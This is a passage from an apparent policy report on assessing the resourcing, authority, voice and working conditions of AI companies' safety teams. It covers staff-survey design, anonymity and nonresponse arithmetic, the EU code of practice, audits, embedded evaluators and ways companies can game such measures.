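The questions below are based on the instruments named in the last column, but their wording is new and untested. "Agreement" means a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5), with a separate "don't know" option.

| Condition | Question or statement | Answers | Draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resourcing | In the last release, did management cut the time for testing after you had agreed a plan? | No; by up to a quarter; by more; there was no plan; don't know | New |
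| Resourcing | How many of your planned tests did you shorten or skip? | None; one or two; three or more; don't know | Research on care that nurses leave undone |
| Resourcing | The last time you requested extra compute, how long did you wait? | Under a day; up to a week; longer; never got it; made no request | New |
| Resourcing | My team has enough people to test every danger on its list. | Agreement | Practice Environment Scale, staffing |
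| Influence | The last time your team recommended delaying a release, what did management do? | Delayed it in full; delayed it for less time; refused with reasons; refused without reasons; we recommended no delay; don't know | FAA survey |
| Influence | When a launch date and a safety test conflict, my managers protect the test. | Agreement | FAA survey |
| Influence | Our reports to executives are as blunt as our private conversations. | Agreement | New |
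| Voice | Where did you take your most recent safety concern? | Nowhere; only to colleagues I trust; to a manager; to another internal channel; I had none | NRC, willingness to raise concerns |
| Voice | Do you know how to raise a concern here without giving your name? | Yes; no | NRC, alternative channel |
| Voice | People who raise concerns here later find themselves left out. | Agreement, reversed | NRC, retaliation |
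| Voice | In my team I can admit that I ran a test wrongly. | Agreement | Edmondson's scale |
| Working conditions | In the three weeks before the last release, how many full days off did you have? | 0–1; 2–3; 4–5; 6 or more | British Management Standards tool, demands |
| Working conditions | I can do my job well in normal working hours. | Agreement | AHRQ survey, staffing and work pace |
| Working conditions | When I am tired, I miss things in test results. | Agreement, reported alone | Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, stress recognition |

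Seven of these ask for facts. An employee who is reluctant to criticise her managers may still report that she had one day off in three weeks, and the assessor can compare her colleagues' answers with the calendar. Factual questions need answer options that cover what happens in practice. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), companies could answer that they had released the version they tested, that they had changed it and described the changes, or that they had changed it without describing the changes. OpenAI chose the first option, although it had repeated only its automated tests on the final version. An option for partly repeated tests would have captured this.

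The question about where staff took a concern lists trusted colleagues as an option because many concerns go no further. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). An assessor who asked only about formal reports would miss these conversations. The options deliberately leave out journalists and other outsiders because ticking such a box could create evidence against the employee.

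The statement about people being left out is based on what insiders have told AIWI. In *Call on AI companies*, one insider expected using an official channel to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. That is a reason to ask staff whether they know about the anonymous channel rather than assume they have read the policy.

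Each question should also cover only one thing. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Movchan Agency in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Someone who didn't challenge a colleague's exaggerated sales figure would be included in the 82%, along with someone who didn't mention a dangerous test result. Before using the figure, a reader would also want to know how many people answered, how the agency found them, and how it checked where they worked.

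Adapting a scale can make its scores incomparable with the original's. *Safety First* (2026), a study of AI use at work, measured psychological safety with 11 statements based on Edmondson's ideas, whereas Edmondson used seven. It also had people rate how far they agreed with each statement instead of how accurate it was. One statement, about whether team members raise concerns over plans and decisions, would suit a safety team well. Another is about feeling safe to offer half-formed ideas, but a tester could feel safe doing that and still be afraid to report that she had invalidated a week of results.

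### Testing the questions in interviews

Before the survey, someone from the outside host should ask each of five to eight people to answer the questions aloud and explain what the words mean to them. One tester may take "the last release" to mean the public launch, while another takes it to mean the day the company's own engineers began using the model. Someone may answer that management did not cut the time, even though the plan allowed far too little from the start. The assessor would then define "release" in the question and keep the statement about having enough people as a check on the plan itself.

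In a team of 12, interviewing six testers would use up half the team and make the host familiar with how each of them talks. Most of the interviewees can be former testers who have moved to other teams, with one or two current testers to catch anything that has changed.

### Protecting people in a small team

A common rule is to withhold results for any group with fewer than a set number of replies, often between five and ten. Under the FAA researchers' minimum of eight, a team of 12 testers with a 60% response rate would fall just short, with seven replies. The host can report the testers together with another team that faces the same launch dates, or replace their results with a summary of confidential interviews. It has to fix the groups before the survey opens so that a manager can't hide a bad score by splitting a team.

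A minimum group size doesn't protect people's answers if readers can work them out by subtracting one result from another. Suppose the host publishes an average of 3.50 for all 12 testers and 3.73 for the 11 who aren't managers. The 12 scores add up to 42 and the 11 scores to 41, so the manager must have answered 1. A unanimous result also reveals each person's answer, for example if all eight people in a group say they didn't raise their concern with anyone. The host can avoid this by reporting very high and very low figures as ranges, such as "over 80%".

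Answers to background questions identify people more easily than most employees realise. If a survey offers five roles, four bands of length of service and two offices, there are 40 possible combinations, so a department of 60 would have an average of 1.5 people in each. Asking only which broad group someone belongs to and whether they manage people is safer. Free-text comments are useful but often recognisable, so the survey host should paraphrase them and remove references to particular tests.

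For the most sensitive questions, survey researchers sometimes add random noise to the answers. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. If 600 of 1,000 employees answer "yes", about 500 of them did so because they tossed heads. The other 100 are from the roughly 500 who tossed tails and answered truthfully, or about 20%. The margin of error is about 6 points. With 36 respondents it would be about 32 points, so this method works across a large company but is too imprecise for its safety team.

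### Fielding the survey and counting the people who don't answer

Two or three weeks is usually long enough to collect answers. The company should give staff working time for the survey, let them use their own devices, and avoid the final days before a launch, when the most overworked people are least likely to reply. The host can send each person a single-use code so that nobody answers twice, and store the codes separately from the answers. Reminders should go to everyone, because a message sent only to those who haven't answered shows them that someone is tracking who has replied.

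Suppose 28 of a team's 40 members answer the survey, and 18 of them agree that their managers protect safety tests from pressure to meet launch dates. That is 64% of those who answered. The share of the whole team that agrees could be anywhere from 45% (18 of 40), if all 12 who did not answer disagree, to 75% (30 of 40), if they all agree. The company should publish the result as "64% of respondents, and between 45% and 75% of the team".

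The usual formula for sampling error would give a narrower range, about 54% to 74%, but it assumes that the 12 people who didn't respond resemble a random selection from the team. That may be true if they were on holiday, but it is hard to believe if the company has recently dismissed a critic. The wider range needs no assumption about them and is still useful for some questions. For example, a majority of the whole team agrees if at least three of the 12 do.

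The range of possible results for the whole staff widens quickly as fewer people answer. AI Impacts, a research group, received answers from about a tenth of the people it approached for a survey in December 2024, Smartmania reports. If a tenth of a company's staff answered a survey and 64% of them agreed with a statement, the share of all staff who agree could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. A large number of replies doesn't by itself narrow this range, because it depends on the share of staff who answered.

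Results from different years should also be compared as ranges. If 30 of the 40 answer the following year and 18 agree again, the published figure falls from 64% to 60% even though the same number of people agreed. The new range, 45% to 70%, overlaps almost entirely with the old one, so the survey gives no real evidence of a decline.

### When a team average means something

Before relying on a team's average, the assessor can calculate how closely its members agree. Two teams of six testers could both average 4 on the statement about protecting tests, with answers of 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 in one team and 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 5 in the other.

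James, Demaree and Wolf proposed a widely used measure of agreement, r<sub>wg</sub>, in 1984. It compares the variance of a team's answers (a measure of how far they spread around the average) with the variance expected if people picked options at random. On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. The first team's answers have a variance of 0.4, so its agreement is 1 − 0.4/2, or 0.8. The second team's variance is 2.4, which gives −0.2, and researchers normally treat a negative result as 0. Many accept a team average only if agreement is at least 0.7, but that threshold is a convention. It is also rather lenient, because people seldom use all five options equally even when they have no shared opinion.

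Disagreement is often worth investigating. The two testers who answered 2 may work on cyberattacks and have lost time to the last launch, while the other four did not. In a group discussion, the host can ask the whole team what would lead people to answer differently, without trying to identify who gave the low answers. Answers about personal experience, such as days off, need not agree, so the assessor should report their distribution instead of an average.

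### Comparing groups

Without outside benchmarks, the most informative comparisons are between groups in the same company. If 40% of safety staff, 42% of product staff and 45% of researchers say they can do their jobs well in normal hours, the company has a general problem with workload. If the figures are 40%, 70% and 75%, it has probably under-resourced safety. Comparing groups also removes some of the bias common to all of them, such as a reluctance to criticise a company they own shares in.

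The survey should also treat managers and the people who report to them as separate groups. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* adds that several workers questioned how seriously management takes safety. A survey of both groups could show how widespread that doubt is, which so few sources can't.

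If managers are much more positive than testers about how executives respond to concerns, testers' concerns may not be reaching executives. Managers could also be less positive than testers if they have heard executives reject advice that testers think is still under review. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that the "tone at the top" ultimately drives every part of a company's culture. If so, senior managers who rate that culture are partly rating themselves, and their answers should never replace their staff's.

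The gap between two groups is less certain than either group's figure. Suppose 64% of respondents in the safety team of 40 agree on a question, and 140 of 200 product staff answer the same question. If 112 of those 140 (80%) agree, the gap is 16 points. Had the other 60 product staff answered, the product figure could have been anywhere from 56% to 86%. With full responses from both groups, safety staff could have been anywhere from 41 points below product staff to 19 points above. The extremes are unlikely, since they require the missing people in the two departments to hold opposite views. A 16-point gap is still a reason to look at the decision log, but it isn't enough to conclude that management has failed.

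### Reporting back, acting and repeating

Staff should get the results within about a month, on the same day as the board, with the response rate and the exact wording of every question. The assessor then compares the factual answers with records. If nine of 12 testers say that management cut their time, but the release calendar shows no change, the model may have reached them late while the deadline did not move.

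Managers should choose two or three problems, name the person responsible for each, and give a date for reporting progress. Asking for concerns can do harm if little follows, as shown by the hospital programme in which staff rated their wards lower after executives asked for their concerns. Managers should address the problem behind a score. For example, a poster campaign might increase agreement that managers protect tests, but moving a launch date because the tests were incomplete would give staff a real reason to agree. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a tool that an organisation can deploy. It argues that culture affects which safety actions staff see as legitimate, but that the actions still have to be carried out.

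The company should repeat the full survey each year and part of it each quarter. It should report arrivals and departures beside each new result, because turnover alone can change a score. If six of 12 testers agree with a statement and four of those who disagree resign, agreement rises from 50% to 75% even though nobody has changed their mind.

### How staff surveys fail

Staff may answer favourably to protect the company's value, and with it their own equity. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Most of his former colleagues presumably still have something to gain. According to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), Anthropic is now a public company worth about $1 trillion, so a leaked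 survey could move its share price. This pressure would most likely show up as a mismatch between the opinions staff give and the facts they report. For example, 90% might say their managers protect safety tests while half report skipping three or more. The pressure is worse if managers' bonuses depend on the scores, because managers then have a reason to coach their staff.

The signs of survey fatigue are a falling response rate, more "don't know" answers, and people choosing the same option for every question. The statement about people being left out helps to detect this last habit, because someone who strongly agrees with both it and every favourable statement has probably stopped reading. Cutting questions helps, but staff may also have stopped answering because nothing changed after the last survey. The host can check by asking people to name one thing the company did in response to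 that survey.

Changing a question's wording between rounds can make scores rise when nothing has improved. "My managers protect the test" and "my managers care about safety" sound similar, but the second will probably score higher because a manager who cares about safety can still compromise the test to meet a launch date. If a question has to change, the host should include both versions in one round and start a new data series with the new version.

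A company can also publish selectively. Warning signs include a single overall score, results for the whole company but not for the safety team, and a report that arrives months late or only after a launch. To make omissions visible, the company should give the board and an outsider the full questionnaire, the list of staff groups and the publication date before anyone answers. If the questionnaire had 14 questions and the report covers nine, the board or the outsider can ask for the results of the other five.

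## What regulators, auditors and outside raters can verify

A company's board can ask to see survey results that management left out of its report, but a regulator, auditor or outside rater can do so only if a law, a contract or the company's promise gives them the right. As of December 2026, most of those rights concern the models more than the people who test them.

### The EU code of practice

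The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to covering all four conditions. Three measures in its safety and security chapter deal with staff.

Measure 8.1 requires companies to define who oversees severe risks from their models, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives assurance that it is adequate. One way to comply is to put support and monitoring under an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. OpenAI has a vice-president of research and safety, so an assessor there should ask whether she or someone else is in charge of support and monitoring.

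Under Measure 8.2, a company's management bodies oversee whether these people get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The measure sets no minimum, so a developer with 10 testers and a developer with 100 could both claim to comply. A regulator would need something like the earlier workload calculation to check either claim.

Under Measure 8.3 of the code, companies should promote a healthy risk culture. One example of an indicator is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns about severe risks, know the channels for doing so, and are familiar with the company's risk framework. Other examples are that staff can challenge decisions, that they use the reporting channels and the company acts on what they report, and that nobody suffers retaliation for informing the authorities. These are only examples, so a company can follow the code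 without running a survey. If it does run one, it doesn't have to publish the results.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary and Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way.

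Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unlikely to fine a company just for having no staff survey, but it could ask a signatory how it judged its safety resources to be appropriate. A company that had never compared its staff with the work would struggle to answer.

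### Standards, audits and the White House accord

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, also covers resources and staff voice. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and provide the resources the management system needs. Its controls include documenting staff and computing resources and having a process for reporting concerns. Its guidance recommends confidential or anonymous reporting and protection from reprisals. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, as they did for Anthropic in January 2025. However, the company chooses which activities the certificate covers and can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. A certificate shows that a reporting process exists, but not whether staff are willing to use it.

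Audits under Illinois's SB 315 will begin in 2028. How much they reveal about safety teams will depend on what the auditors check. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework would not object if that framework gave the safety team no power.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary promises about their safety controls. The text encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An auditor of internal controls might well examine who can stop a release, but the word "or" means a company can keep the promise by hiring an evaluator who only tests models.

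### Embedded evaluators in December 2026

In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has done more to keep the promise. In mid-October it began giving METR this access, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

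Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture fits this standard poorly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

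OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce says its six-week pilot, due to start in early December, is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and can explain publicly what limited its work.

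A safety researcher told the US broadcaster NPR that none of the four organisations assessing OpenAI can read its internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Their work covers the technology rather than the safety team, so an assessor who wanted to know whether managers follow the team's advice would have to negotiate access to the decision log separately.

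An evaluator with good access may still be unable to publish its evidence. METR saw internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the missing details could help others speed up AI development.

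### How the Future of Life Institute grades governance

The Future of Life Institute has no special access to AI developers. For its 2026 index, it collected public documents, press reports and answers to a 35-question survey, and sorted them into grading sheets for seven outside experts. Each expert graded only the domains that suited their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept individual grades confidential.

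The governance and accountability domain has four indicators. One covers the company's legal structure and whether it puts safety before profit. The other three cover how much of the whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether staff seem able to report concerns safely. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

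These grades provide a lot of information about formal voice and very little about resourcing or working conditions. The index covers authority mainly under another domain, safety frameworks. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims, assumes official reports are truthful, and may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to document. The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C doesn't reflect the Hugging Face attack or the October dismissals.

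Companies are hard to grade when information is missing. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. An F can therefore mean that a company's practices are bad or that it disclosed too little to judge. The institute also campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios notes. These views are a reason to read the evidence the institute publishes behind its grades, but they don't make the grades wrong.

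### A ladder of evidence

An assessor can rank the evidence for a company's claim by how hard it would be for the company to produce if the claim were false. The table ranks evidence this way for the claim "our safety team can delay a release".

| Level | What the assessor obtains | Who can usually get it | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Company statement | An executive makes the claim in public or in a survey answer | Anyone | "Can delay" may mean "can ask for a delay" |
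| 2. Written rule | A procedure under which a launch waits for the team's approval | Anyone, if the company publishes it | An executive can waive it, or nobody has ever used it |
| 3. Record of its use | A dated objection, and a launch date that moved because of it | Board, auditor or regulator | The launch was late anyway, or the company shows only its best case |
| 4. Confirmation by staff | Testers who worked on that release separately describe the same events | Someone free to interview any employee in private | Managers coached the testers, or the testers are afraid |

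OpenAI says it holds models back when it needs to. Under its rules, the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend a delay. The committee's chair testified that it had twice formally requested a delay. Sworn testimony is better evidence than a press statement, but a log and the testers' own accounts would be better still. On the public evidence, the company's claim therefore reaches the third level for the committee but fails at the second for the Safety Advisory Group.

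The assessor should also look for evidence against the claim, starting with the last time the team asked for a delay and didn't get one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that model evaluators likewise try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Such checks can change a conclusion. METR drew on a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

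### One developer's profile

Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff, 150 of whom work full time on safety. An assessor with access to its records and staff scores each condition out of 10.

| Condition | Findings | Best evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resourcing | 15% of technical staff work on safety; testers supplied 95% of the person-days that the year's releases needed | Payroll and test records, confirmed by testers | 9 |
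| Authority and influence | The rules let the team advise only; it recommended six delays and management granted none | Written rules and decision log, confirmed by testers | 1 |
| Voice | The company answered 11 of 12 reports within ten days; a year later, all 12 reporters had the same pay and prospects as their colleagues | Reporting records and personnel files | 8 |
| Working conditions | 9% of safety staff resigned, against 10% of other technical staff; they scored 3.8 out of 5 for demands | Payroll and staff survey | 8 |

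The first developer's average is 6.5. A second developer that scored 6, 7, 6 and 7 would have the same average, although its safety team can sometimes stop a release and the first developer's team never has. The 150 people at the first developer can find dangers, report them freely and finish work on time, but the model is still released on the planned date.

A rater who must publish a single figure could use the lowest score, which is 1 for the first company and 6 for the second. A geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, gives 4.9 and 6.5. That separates the two companies, but readers would still take 4.9 to mean a mediocre company rather than a powerless team. The scores are also partly guesswork, because nobody knows whether 95% of the needed testing deserves a 9 or an 8, so readers need to see the findings beside the scores.

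The profile should mark any condition the assessor couldn't examine as "not shown". Averaging only the remaining scores would reward companies for hiding their worst records. For example, if the first company refused to hand over its rules and decision log, its result would rise from 6.5 to 8.3, the average of its other three scores.

### Gaming the measures

Relabelling staff is the easiest way to improve a profile. If the invented developer moved 50 engineers who filter spam into the safety department, its safety share would rise from 15% to 20% with no increase in testing. An assessor can catch this by comparing the lists of names from two years and asking the new arrivals what they worked on last month. The assessor should also choose the date of the count and keep it secret, because managers could otherwise move people in for a week.

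Managers may also coach staff before a survey or interview. The assessor can check factual answers against records and ask staff privately whether anyone discussed the answers with them beforehand.

Trivial recommendations are harder to spot, since the safety team may make them in good faith. Suppose the invented team made 20 recommendations in the year, and management accepted 14 (70%) but refused the other six, all of which were for delays. If the team also recommended 40 small changes to documents and management accepted them all, the acceptance rate would rise to 90%, even though management had still refused every delay. This is another reason to count delays separately in the decision log.

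A company can also influence the result of an assessment by choosing the assessor. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to come on site. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. A company that can approve both the people and the report has too much control, though screening visitors for security risks is reasonable. A board committee or a regulator could choose the assessor instead, and the company would keep only a right to object for stated reasons.

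### What disclosure costs

Developers worry most that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and one precaution under discussion is to have employees watch the evaluators at work, according to Reuters. This could make sense while an evaluator reads code, but it would ruin a private interview with a tester. According to CNBC, Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, says that former colleagues already worry about searches of their personal phones for messages to third parties. Developers could keep interviews about staffing and pressure separate from technical work, because a tester doesn't need to describe the model's design to explain that her manager cut three days from a test.

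Publishing headcounts carries a smaller risk of poaching than publishing data on strain. Rivals can already find most safety researchers on LinkedIn, so they would learn little from a count by team without names. But if a company published that one team's workload score had collapsed, recruiters would know which team to approach. The company could give such results to its board and auditor immediately and publish them a year later.

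Assessments also take up testers' time. If each of the 12 testers in the earlier workload example spent three days a year on assessments, they would lose 36 of their 1,680 testing days, or about 2%. That time is justified if the results change something, but not if the company runs an annual survey only because the EU code mentions one. To discourage this, regulators can ask the company each year for one decision it changed because of the results, and then check with the staff affected.
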